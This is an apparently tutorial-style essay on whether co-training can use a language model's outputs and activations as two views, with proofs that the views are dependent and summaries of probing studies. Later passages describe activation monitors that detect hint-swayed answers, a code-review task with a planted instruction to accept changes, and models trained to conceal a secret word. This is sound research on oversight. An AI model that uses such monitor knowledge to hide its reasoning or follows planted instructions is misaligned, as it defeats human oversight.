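# Outputs and activations as nested views of a language model, and what co-training can still do with them

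## What are the two views, and how would one teach the other?

Co-training is a machine learning method for tasks with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It needs two descriptions of every example, called views. A classifier trained on one view labels new examples for a classifier trained on the other, and vice versa. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, introduced the method and used it to classify web pages. They also proved a guarantee for it that holds when the two views are independent of each other given the label.

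A single run of a large language model seems to offer two views of a question: the output, which is the text the model produces, and the activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes while producing that text. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record both. But the model computes its output from its activations, so the views are nested, meaning that anyone with the activations could in principle work out the output. Whether co-training can use nested views depends on what the method requires of its views, and why.

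### Outputs, activations and probes

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 yes/no questions on a new subject. The correct answer is yes for half of them and no for the other half, and the model gets 50 wrong in each half. An expert has checked 12 of the questions, but nobody knows which of the model's other answers are wrong. Each question's label is its correct answer. The goal is to find a classifier that predicts the labels more accurately than the model's answers do, without paying the expert to check the remaining 988 questions.

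Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, mixing in information from earlier positions. The activations are these intermediate vectors, one for each layer and position. The model uses the final layer's vector at the last position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The next token is either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. To produce a longer reply, the model appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The output on a yes/no question may be a single token or a paragraph of reasoning that ends with a verdict.

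A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The most common form uses the activation vector v from a fixed layer and position, such as a middle layer at the last token of each question. The probe computes a weighted sum, w·v + b, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the label is yes. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until these probabilities fit the labels in the training set, and leaves the language model unchanged.

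A dozen trusted labels are too few to train such a probe well. It has several thousand weights, so it can fit twelve labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which are useless on new questions. More labels would help, even unreliable ones, and the model has already produced 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct. One could train the probe on these answers as pseudo-labels, which are labels that come from a classifier or a model and may be wrong. The probe's confident predictions could then serve as pseudo-labels for a classifier that reads the outputs.

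### Co-training on web pages

Blum and Mitchell also had few labelled examples. They wanted a program to recognise course home pages among the web pages of computer science departments. Labelling pages by hand was slow, while a crawler could collect millions of unlabelled ones. Each page came with two kinds of text, the words on the page and the words in other pages' links to it. In one of their examples, a link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty member's page. If it does, the words on that page are an example of what faculty pages contain, and nobody had to label the page by hand.

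Their algorithm starts from a small set of labelled pages and a small pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats four steps:

1. Train one classifier on the page words of the labelled set, and another on the link words.
2. Let each classifier go through the pool and pick the few pages it is most confident are course pages, and the few it is most confident are not.
3. Add those pages to the labelled set, with the labels the classifiers gave them.
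4. Refill the pool at random from the remaining unlabelled pages.

Each classifier thus trains on pages that the other chose and labelled. The link classifier may assign a confident label to a page with unusual text, which gives the page classifier a kind of example it could not have labelled by itself.

The experiment used 1,051 pages from four universities. 22% were course pages, so always answering "not a course page" would have given an error of 22%. Blum and Mitchell set 263 pages aside for testing and started with 12 labelled pages, 3 positive and 9 negative. Both classifiers were naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words occurred independently. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier added 1 positive and 3 negative pages from a pool of 75, which makes about 240 pseudo-labels on top of the 12 trusted ones. Averaged over five random splits, the page classifier's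 error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%. The link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, and Blum and Mitchell suggest this may be because links contain so few words. The error of a combined classifier, which multiplied the probabilities from the two, fell from 11.1% to 5.0%.

Halving the error with 12 labels is a good result, but it comes from a single data set and a single target. The experiment also doesn't show why the method worked, because it didn't vary how independent the two views were. *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000) addresses that question more directly, reporting that algorithms that exploit a natural, independent split of the features do better than those that ignore it. It also reports that even an artificial split may help when no natural one exists.

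### What the two views must satisfy

Blum and Mitchell's analysis rests on two conditions. One is that each view is enough to determine the label. If x₁ and x₂ are the two views of an example, there must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = the label, on every example that can occur.

This already makes unlabelled examples useful. We can draw every possible page text as a dot on the left and every possible set of link words as a dot on the right, then add a line for each page in the collection, joining its text to its link words. If two pages with different texts have the same link words, their lines meet at one dot on the right. That dot can have only one label, so the two pages must share a label, even if we don't yet know which. The same is true of all pages connected by a chain of lines. In a favourable case, there are N dots on each side, half of them positive, and every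 pairing within a class is equally likely. Then on the order of N log N unlabelled pages are enough to connect all the dots into two groups, one per class, and one trusted label in each group determines the rest.

How well this works depends on which dots the lines connect. Blum and Mitchell mention in passing the least helpful case, in which the two views are always identical. Each dot then has a line only to its own copy, so no chain forms and we learn about only one dot from each trusted label.

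The other condition rules such cases out by a wide margin. It is conditional independence given the label: once one knows the label, the first view gives no further information about the second. In symbols,

Pr[x₂ | x₁] = Pr[x₂ | label],

and the same with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. If a page is a course page, then its text must give no hint as to which of the many things people write in links to course pages they wrote in links to this one.

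Even among course pages, the words on a page and the words in the links to it are not independent, though different people usually write them. The page of a database course will contain the word "databases", and links to it will contain that word far more often than links to other course pages do. Blum and Mitchell also doubted the independence assumption, for a more abstract reason. If it held, only four pairs of functions would never disagree on the data: the true pair, its exact opposite, "always yes" and "always no". Unlabelled data alone would then narrow the answer to these four, and a slight hint would be enough to choose among them. They took this as a sign that the assumption is perhaps not so plausible.

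### Why independence turns mistakes into noise

Independence is valuable because of how it affects a classifier's mistakes. Blum's lecture slides *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) give an example in which the word "syllabus" appears on a third of course pages and a sixth of all other pages. Let h be the rule that a page is a course page if and only if its text contains "syllabus". This rule misses two thirds of the course pages, so it is too inaccurate to use as it is.

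Its predictions can then serve as pseudo-labels for the link view. By independence, whether a course page contains "syllabus" is unrelated to what the links to it say. For a learner given only the links, the pseudo-labels therefore look just like true labels with two thirds of the yeses and one sixth of the noes flipped at random. The task is now to learn from randomly mislabelled examples, and learning theory already had algorithms for that.

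Random mislabelling is something a learner can average out. Write α for the share of true yeses that come out as no, and β for the share of true noes that come out as yes. Then for any value of the second view,

Pr[pseudo-label is yes | x₂] = β + (1 − α − β) · Pr[label is yes | x₂].

As long as α + β is below 1, the right-hand side rises with the true probability. Link words typical of course pages will be pseudo-labeled yes about a third of the time and other link words about a sixth of the time, so with enough pages the difference becomes clear. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) prove more generally that ranking examples by how strongly they point to one class gives the same order under the noisy labels as under the true ones, so only the cut-off between yes and no shifts.

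The cut-off can still cause trouble. In the syllabus case, a third of course pages and a sixth of other pages get a yes. Both rates are below one half, so a learner that maximizes agreement with the pseudo-labels will answer no to everything. Blum and Mitchell's remedy is to add more noise by turning a randomly chosen third of the noes into yeses. Course pages then carry the wrong label with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and other pages with probability 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9. The two error rates are now equal and below one half, so the majority label is correct for every kind of link. When α and β are unknown, one can try many amounts of flipping and compare the results on held-out data. In the extended version of Blum and Mitchell's paper, this comparison gives the two pseudo-labels equal weight, however rare one of them is. They add that their experiment was sensitive to this balance, which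 they controlled through the numbers of positive and negative pages that each classifier added per round.

A predictor h is weakly useful if it labels at least a fraction ε of the examples positive, and if an example it labels positive is truly positive with a probability at least ε above the base rate. The theorem assumes that the views are independent given the label, and that some efficient algorithm can learn the right kind of function on the second view from randomly mislabelled data. Under these assumptions, a weakly useful h on the first view, plus unlabelled examples, is enough to learn the label to any desired accuracy.

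The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Let p be the share of all examples that are positive, c the share on which h says yes, and q the share of those yeses that are right. The rule finds qc of the p positives, so α = 1 − qc/p. It raises a false alarm on (1 − q)c of the 1 − p negatives, so β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p). Adding the two gives

α + β = 1 − c(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

Weak usefulness means that c and q − p are both at least ε. Because p(1 − p) is also at most 1/4, α + β is at most 1 − 4ε². The noise-tolerant algorithm only requires this sum to be below 1.

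### The 1,000 questions again

By this standard, the language model is an excellent source of pseudo-labels. It mislabels 50 of the 500 questions whose true answer is yes and 50 of the 500 whose true answer is no, so α and β are both 0.1. Their sum is 0.2, compared with 5/6 for the syllabus rule. If a second description of the questions were independent of the model's answers given the true label, a classifier trained on that description, with the model's answers as labels, could be more accurate than the model.

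Suppose that the second description reveals the topic, and that 100 of the 500 questions with the true answer yes are about medicine. Independence then requires the model to be wrong on about 10 of these, as on any other hundred. Nine out of ten pseudo-labels are right in every topic, and a classifier that learns the prevailing pattern will correct the tenth. Suppose instead that all 50 mistakes are on questions about drug interactions, and that the model gets every such question wrong. Its accuracy, α and β are unchanged, but a learner that can recognise questions about drug interactions now finds 50 examples, all labelled no. It will learn to answer no to such questions, and more data of the same kind will make it more certain.

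Both views and both classifiers can be deterministic, because the probabilities come from drawing a question at random. Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of the 500 questions whose correct answer is yes, and a second classifier is wrong on 100 of them. If 10 of the second classifier's errors fall among the model's 50 mistakes and 90 among the other 450 questions, its error rate is one in five in both groups, so its errors are independent of the model's. If it is instead wrong on all 50 of the model's mistakes and on 50 other questions, it is just as accurate, but its errors depend heavily on the model's. Independence of the views is a stronger condition, because every classifier that could be built on the second view must then have the same error rate in both groups.

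### How far the conditions bend

The theorem describes a single pass, from a weak rule on one view to a good classifier on the other, but the experiment ran a loop in which both classifiers kept adding labels. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, use the same independence assumption to bound two classifiers' errors by how often they disagree, but they see "no apparent relationship" between the theorem and the algorithm. Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, explain that independence is so strong an assumption that one pass suffices, whereas the loop can work under a weaker condition called expansion, in which examples that only one view is sure about keep turning up.

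The condition that each view must determine the label is easier to relax. The model's yes-or-no answer doesn't meet it, because it is wrong on 100 questions in 1,000. The extended version of the 1998 paper covers such cases with a second theorem. Let p₁₁ be the share of examples on which f₁ and f₂ both output yes, p₀₀ the share on which both output no, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares on which they disagree. As long as independence holds, so that x₂ is a random draw from its class whatever x₁ is, it is enough that p₁₁p₀₀ exceeds p₁₀p₀₁ by some margin. If f₁ is the model's answer and f₂ is a perfect classifier on the second view, the first product is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, well above the second, which is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

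Blanchard and colleagues go further and drop the requirement that either view determine the label. They require only that, on the second view, neither class be a mixture of the other class and something else. This holds, for instance, when each class has some examples that could never belong to the other. Their proof, like both of Blum and Mitchell's, still treats the first classifier's mistakes as random noise for the second view, which is justified only by the assumption that the views are independent given the label.

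## What determines what when a language model answers?

Suppose one of the 1,000 questions asks whether grapefruit juice interacts with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The correct answer is yes, but the model answers no. We can trace this answer through the model to see which activations determine it, and how much of the text we could work out from the activations and vice versa.

### From activations to the next token

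Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position. To update the last position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. It then multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the last position's vector. The second part is a small neural network that updates each position's vector separately.

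A layer computes its output from the vectors that enter it, the order of their positions, and its own weights, which stay the same after training. The vectors at all positions entering layer 20 are therefore enough to compute those entering layer 21, and so on up to the next-token probabilities. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the proposition in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that, for any layer, the vectors at all positions determine the next-token probabilities.

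They also checked it by swapping activations between two questions. They ran SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, on "What is the capital of Australia?" and on "What language is spoken in France?". Then they repeated the second run, but replaced its vectors at one layer with those from the first run before computing the remaining layers. The model answered "Canberra" whichever of the 30 layers they chose, with exactly the same probabilities as in the first run. The same held at all 24 layers of another small model. The claim follows from the equations, so it doesn't depend on this one pair of prompts, and the test mainly confirms that the code matches the equations.

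The vector at a single position in a middle layer is not enough to finish the computation, because layer 21 and those above it also use the vectors at the positions of "grapefruit" and "simvastatin". If we kept the last position's vector and swapped the others for vectors from a different question, attention would average the wrong values and the answer could change. Most probes use only a single vector of this kind, so they have less information than the model's later layers. After the final layer, the last position's vector alone determines the probabilities. The earliest layer at which a probe can predict the answer is a separate, empirical question.

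### Recording before or after the answer

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to "no" and 0.3 to "yes". Under greedy decoding it always outputs the most probable token, so the answer is "no" and the activations determine it completely. Under sampling it outputs "yes" in about three runs out of ten. We can write the answer as g(a, u), where a is the activations and u is a random number independent of the question. We can work out the 0.7 from activations recorded at the end of the question, but not the result of the draw. Whether this randomness can give co-training the independence it needs is a separate question.

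Once the model processes its own answer as input, the activations also identify which answer was sampled, because the vectors at the answer's position differ between "yes" and "no". If the model samples 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, activations recorded just before the verdict already depend on all 200 sampled tokens, and the only randomness they don't reflect is in sampling the verdict.

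It therefore matters when activations are recorded for training a probe on the model's answers. If the recording includes the answer token, the probe can match every pseudo-label by recognising that token, without any information about drugs. This is easy to avoid with one-token answers, because a model that stops after "no" doesn't compute activations for that "no" unless someone runs it for one more step.

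### From the transcript back to the activations

The prompt, the answer and the weights together determine the activations. Chance affects a sampled answer only through the choice of tokens, and the transcript records those choices. We can therefore recover the activations by running the whole transcript through the model once, without generating new tokens, and saving the vectors. Qasim and colleagues had six models generate 30 tokens each with greedy decoding, first with the usual method of storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, and then by recomputing everything from the text at every step. Both methods produced the same tokens.

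Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) make practical use of this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*. They study monitors, which are classifiers that predict something about a model's behaviour from its activations. They replay the recorded tokens through the model and save the resulting activations, instead of saving those from the original run. In five training runs on the model Qwen3-14B, monitors trained on replayed activations did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on the original ones. They kept the batch size, numerical precision and software versions the same in both cases, because these settings can change how the computer rounds intermediate results.

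Without the weights, a transcript doesn't determine the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They took activations from prompts that didn't mention the word and gave them to a second language model, which they had trained to answer questions about activations. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspects a model's internals. Since the word wasn't in the prompts, the information about it in the activations must have come from the weights. Someone who has only a transcript from a commercial chatbot therefore can't compute the chatbot's activations, however much computing power they have.

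### Do the activations identify the prompt?

Activations clearly depend on the prompt, but it is less obvious that they preserve all of it, because several steps inside a transformer, taken individually, lose information. Normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size, so two vectors that differ only in length become identical.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the model as a whole nevertheless loses no information about the prompt. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. By their theorem, different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position.

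The proof treats the weights as the variable. Take two prompts s and s′, write r(s; θ) for the vector that prompt s produces at the top of the last position when the weights are θ, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The function h is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. All the operations in the model are real-analytic, meaning that near any point they equal a convergent power series, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in it. A single setting of the weights that keeps the two prompts apart rules out the first case. In one such setting, an attention head attends to the first token where the prompts differ and copies it to the last position. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability that any pair of them collides is also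 zero. This remains true after training, because gradient descent steps can't concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on such a thin set.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions by comparing the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found none that coincided at any layer of the models they tested. The closest pair at the top layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results in two models. They again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

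Given a layer's vectors at every position, an algorithm can recover the prompt word for word. It starts at the first position, whose vector depends only on the first token, and tries tokens until one reproduces the recorded vector. It then recovers each later token in the same way, using the tokens already found. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, run through GPT-2 Small, it got every token right and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The paper leaves to future work an efficient algorithm that needs only the vector at the last position.

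The argument holds for an idealised model whose weights and activations are exact real numbers. Actual computers round these numbers, so some collisions must exist. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are possible vectors. The colliding prompts may well be gibberish that nobody will ever type. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested how much rounding causes collisions between ordinary prompts in Llama and Qwen models. Rounding the activations to 8 bits caused none, while rounding to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in the deeper layers.

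*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers aren't invertible in the strict mathematical sense, and become so only when their inputs are restricted to actual sequences of tokens.

von Strauss also extends the theorem to the last-position vector at every layer, which adds something to the earlier point about middle layers. The later layers can't compute the answer from that one vector. But if the vector identifies the prompt, someone with the weights and unlimited time could find the prompt, run the model on it, and obtain the next-token probabilities that way.

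Up to rounding, then, anyone who has the weights can compute the activations from a full transcript, or the transcript from the activations. Nobody could reconstruct the activations from the answer alone, because a "no" takes a single bit and the model gives it to hundreds of the 1,000 questions.

### Equal information that isn't equally easy to use

All of this allows unlimited computation, whereas a linear probe computes one weighted sum. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. In standard information theory, an intercepted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans before decryption as after, because unlimited computation can turn one version into the other. But the decrypted version is far more useful to any real reader, whose computation is limited.

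Their definition starts from what the reader is able to compute. Let V be the set of prediction rules the reader may use, such as all linear probes. Each rule f takes a view x and returns a probability f[x](y) for every possible label y. The set must also allow the reader to ignore the view. The uncertainty left after seeing the view X is the average surprise under the best rule in the set,

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V.

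H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the rules get no view at all. The usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

In the running example, half of the labels are yes, so a reader with no view faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Given only the model's answers, the best rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to the model's answer. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the answers provide 0.53 bits of usable information. The wording of a question determines its correct answer, so the text of the questions provides the full bit if V contains every possible rule. If V contains only rules that add up a weight for each word, the same text may provide almost no usable information.

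The model computes its activations from that text. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, this computation can't add information about the label in the standard sense, but it can add usable information. If a linear probe on the activations were right 95% of the time and gave each prediction a probability of 0.95, the activations would give linear probes at least 0.71 bits of usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the theorem because computing a feature can only make existing information more usable, just as word embeddings are easier to learn from than raw strings of words.

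Processing can also make information harder to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation encoding the label in a highly nonlinear form may contain a lot of information about it but very little that a simple classifier can use. So a probe on a middle layer may fail to find the correct answer about simvastatin even if the layer contains that information.

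The number of trusted labels matters too. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from n examples, with probability 1 − 2δ. One term of the bound grows with the richness of V. The other is 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where B limits the magnitude of the log of a predicted probability. For yes/no labels, B is at least 1 bit, because one of the two labels always gets a probability of one half or less. With the expert's 12 labels and δ = 0.05, this second term is at least 1.4 bits, but a yes/no label carries at most 1 bit of information. With 1,000 labels, the term could be as low as 0.15 bits. A dozen labels are therefore too few for the bound to guarantee anything about which view is more useful, even if V is very small.

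### Do the original activations make behaviour easier to predict?

If a transcript determines the activations, only experiments can show whether the activations still make anything easier to predict, and the results so far are mixed. Oldfield and colleagues cite 2025 work by Belinda Li and colleagues, who found that some models can explain their own activations better than other models can. But they also cite 2026 work by Millicent Li and colleagues, who found that systems given only the text did just as well on factual recall as systems that put activations into words. They also mention an experiment by Ashuach and colleagues in which probes predicted fairly well whether a model answers correctly, using activations the same model produced when given only a description of the nouns and entities in the question.

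*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broad negative result on whether reading a model's activations helps predict its behaviour. The study collected odd behaviours of language models and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Access to any of three tools for reading the target model's activations didn't improve its predictions, and two other predictor models gave the same result.

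This could mean that the activations add nothing to the text, or that the tools lose what the activations add. The tools' verbal descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never a causal link between them. The researchers leave open whether the activations lack this link or current tools fail to bring it out. In a second test in the same study, which didn't use the tools, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other model. Both predicted the other model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

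Oldfield and colleagues compare activations with other activations instead of with text. Their main task uses posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model answers with a single token, A or B, without reasoning first. Only cases where the model gives the hinted answer are kept. The monitor has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, and the researchers check the prediction against the model's answer to the same question without it.

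The monitor is the same model with a small set of extra weights that become active only after the original conversation ends. It can read the stored results from every position and layer of the conversation but can't change them. To test whether it uses internal states, the researchers added a random vector to the activations in some runs and subtracted it in others. Trained monitors could tell which had been done, even though nothing in the text showed it.

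They trained separate monitors on the original computation and on three altered versions of it, always with the labels of the original run:

- **Paraphrased:** another language model rewords the post.
- **Serialized:** the text stays word for word the same, but the whole conversation sits inside one user message.
- **System prompted:** the conversation stays as it was, with an added opening instruction saying that it is a replay.

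The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and no cut-off between yes and no is needed. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds and data splits. It includes an untrained baseline, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers in the original run.

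| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer gap only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original computation scores highest on every model, but by a small margin. Its lead over the best altered version is largest on Qwen3-32B, at 0.014, so the monitor puts about 14 more pairs in a thousand in the right order. On Gemma-4-12B the lead is 0.004, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero. In a second task, a model reviews proposed code changes, some of which contain a planted instruction to accept them. The lead over the best altered version is about 0.01 on both models tested. On one of them, the simple answer gap averages slightly higher than the monitor, 0.82 against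 0.80, though that difference could also be chance.

A small lead is about what one would expect, because the transcript determines the activations. The serialized version contains every word of the original conversation, and the monitor runs on the same weights, so in principle it could reconstruct the original activations. In practice it has only a few extra weights and one pass through the model to do this. The remaining gap is then a difference in usable information, although Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know where it comes from.

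The original computation helped more on examples where rewording the post changed the label, meaning that the model's answer without the hint depended on the phrasing. Each test set had only about 130 to 170 of these examples. Every method did worse on them, and the AUROC of the answer gap was up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples. The monitors trained on the original computation had the highest average on all four models, often by a wider margin than before. A plausible reason is that when a slight change of wording can change the answer, a slight change of context can too, and the altered activations then carry less information about the original run.

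The label in these experiments, whether a hint swayed the model, is a fact about the model itself. The original activations may not have even this small advantage when the label is a fact about the world, such as whether grapefruit juice interacts with simvastatin.

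## Why does this break the independence that co-training assumes?

Under greedy decoding, the model's answer is a function of its activations, so the two cannot be conditionally independent given the label if the model gets some questions with the same label right and others wrong. The proof is short and uses nothing specific to transformers.

### The proof

Write A for the activations at the end of a question, B for the model's answer and Y for the label. Greedy decoding makes B = g(A), where g stands for the rest of the model's computation. Now suppose that A and B are independent given Y. Among questions with the same label, any statement about A is then independent of any statement about B. "The answer is b" is a statement about B, but it is also a statement about A, because it holds exactly when g(A) = b. It must therefore be independent of itself:

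Pr[B = b | Y = y] = Pr[B = b and g(A) = b | Y = y]

= Pr[B = b | Y = y] · Pr[g(A) = b | Y = y]

= Pr[B = b | Y = y]².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each answer has probability 0 or 1 once we know the label. The label therefore fixes the answer.

In the running example, the model answers no to 50 of the 500 questions whose correct answer is yes, a probability of 0.1. Its square is 0.01, so the condition fails. A model meets the condition only if it is always right, is always wrong, always answers yes or always answers no. A model that is always right leaves a probe nothing to correct, and one that is always wrong only needs its answers reversed. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers carry no information about the label.

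The same four cases follow from Blum and Mitchell's remark that, under independence, only four pairs of functions never disagree. The function g, applied to the activations, never disagrees with the model's answer, so g and the answer would have to form one of these pairs.

The condition is even harder to meet if B is a paragraph instead of a single token. The label would have to determine the whole text, so the model would have to give the same reply, word for word, to all 500 questions whose correct answer is yes. Keeping only the verdict from each reply removes this extra requirement, but some of the verdicts are still wrong.

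The proof also covers a probe that reads only one middle-layer vector, because it doesn't matter how hard g is to compute. By von Strauss's theorem, that vector almost surely identifies the prompt, which determines the greedy answer.

### How strong the dependence is

Conditional mutual information measures how far two views are from being independent given the label:

I(A; B | Y) = H(B | Y) − H(B | A, Y).

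Here H(B | Y) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the model's answer for someone who knows the label. H(B | A, Y) is the uncertainty that remains if they know the activations as well. The difference, I(A; B | Y), is zero exactly when A and B are independent given Y. Under greedy decoding, the activations leave no uncertainty about the answer, so H(B | A, Y) = 0 and

I(A; B | Y) = H(B | Y).

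In both halves of the running example the model is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, which gives

H(B | Y) = −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

Someone who knows the correct answer to a question is unsure only whether the model got it wrong. The 0.469 bits therefore measure uncertainty about which questions the model gets wrong, and the activations remove all of it. No other view could depend more strongly on the model's answers, because H(B | A, Y) is already zero and can't be negative.

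Dasgupta and colleagues point out that co-training assumes this quantity is zero. As future work, they suggest allowing it to be small and bounding the classifiers' errors in terms of its size. For nested views, it is small only when the label nearly fixes the answer. It is 0.081 bits for a model that is wrong on 1% of the questions in each half, but that model makes only ten mistakes per thousand questions to correct.

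The dependence also means that mistaken pseudo-labels no longer look like random noise. Suppose the second view determines the true label and, given that label, is independent of the model's answers. For any value of that view, the pseudo-label is then yes with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and a learner with enough examples can average out the errors. But for any value of the activations, the pseudo-label is yes with probability 1 or 0, so a learner that reads activations receives noiseless labels for the function g. More examples will bring it closer to g, which is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 questions.

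### What agreement is worth when errors are independent

Co-training can use agreement between two classifiers as evidence that both are right, even when nobody has checked the answers. If a second classifier is also wrong on 10% of the questions in each half, independently of the model, then both are right on 810 of the 1,000 questions, both are wrong on 10, and they disagree on the other 180. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (810 out of 820), although each is only 90% accurate by itself.

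The disagreement rate also helps us estimate how accurate the classifiers are. If both have the same error rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the questions. If they disagree on 18% of the questions, e is either 0.1 or 0.9. Both values fit the unlabelled questions equally well, so we need a few trusted labels to tell whether the classifiers are good or nearly always wrong.

Dasgupta and colleagues give the general reason. Under independence, two classifiers can share information only through the label, so they can't share more information than either has about the label. If they largely agree, they must carry a lot of information about it.

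The model's answers carry 0.53 bits of information about the label, so a classifier whose errors are independent of the model's could share at most 0.53 bits with those answers. The classifier above shares 0.32 bits. A copying probe, which predicts the model's answers, including its mistakes, shares a full bit. It can exceed the 0.53-bit limit only because the label isn't its sole connection to the answers.

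### A guarantee that fails for a copy

Dasgupta and colleagues turn this idea into a bound on a classifier's error that anyone can compute from unlabelled data. For yes/no labels, classifiers that always give an answer, and a very large sample, it works as follows. Let h₁ and h₂ be the classifiers on the two views. Consider the examples that h₂ labels yes, and let d be the share of them that h₁ labels no. Let e be the error rate of h₁ on all examples whose true label is yes. If d is below one half, and the same is true for the examples that h₂ labels no, then

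e ≤ d / (1 − 2d).

To see why, let t be the share of true yeses among the examples that h₂ labels yes. By independence, h₁ mislabels its usual proportion e of these true yeses. Each mistake is a disagreement with h₂, so t · e is at most d.

We still need to show that t can't be too small. Among the examples that h₂ labels yes, agreements exceed disagreements by 1 − 2d. Because h₁ labels most of the true noes no, this surplus must come from the true yeses. So t is at least 1 − 2d, and dividing d by t gives the bound. The argument holds only up to swapping the two labels, so we again need a few trusted labels to tell which is which.

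The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks with more unlabelled examples and grows with the number of bits needed to write down the two classifiers. A probe with several thousand weights would need far more than 1,000 questions to make this term small. The table ignores the term and compares three probes with the model's answers, so the model serves as h₂. The error rates in the table are the same for both labels.

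| Probe | Disagreement with the model | Bound on the probe's error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 18% | 28% | 10% |
| Perfect | 10% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Copying | 0% | 0% | 10% |

For the probe with independent errors, the bound is 0.18 / 0.64, or about 28%. This is nearly three times the true error, but the bound is correct, as it is for the perfect probe. For the copying probe, the formula gives an error of 0%, although the probe repeats all 100 of the model's mistakes. The theorem is sound, but its assumption doesn't hold for this pair. Collecting more questions makes the result more misleading, because the sampling term shrinks and the calculated guarantee approaches 0% while the true error stays at 10%.

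Letting the classifiers abstain doesn't fix this. The theorem allows abstentions, and Dasgupta and colleagues count this as a strength, since co-training algorithms usually label only the examples on which they are confident. Suppose a copying probe answers only the 600 questions where the model is most certain, and the model is wrong on 20 of them. The probe never disagrees with the model, so the formula still gives 0%, while the true error is about 3.3%.

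The expert's 12 labels would often expose the false guarantee. If the expert chose the questions at random, there is about a 72% chance that the model is wrong on at least one of them. But finding a mistake doesn't show where the others are. A flexible enough probe can match the expert on those 12 questions and copy the model on the other 988.

### Training for agreement selects the copy

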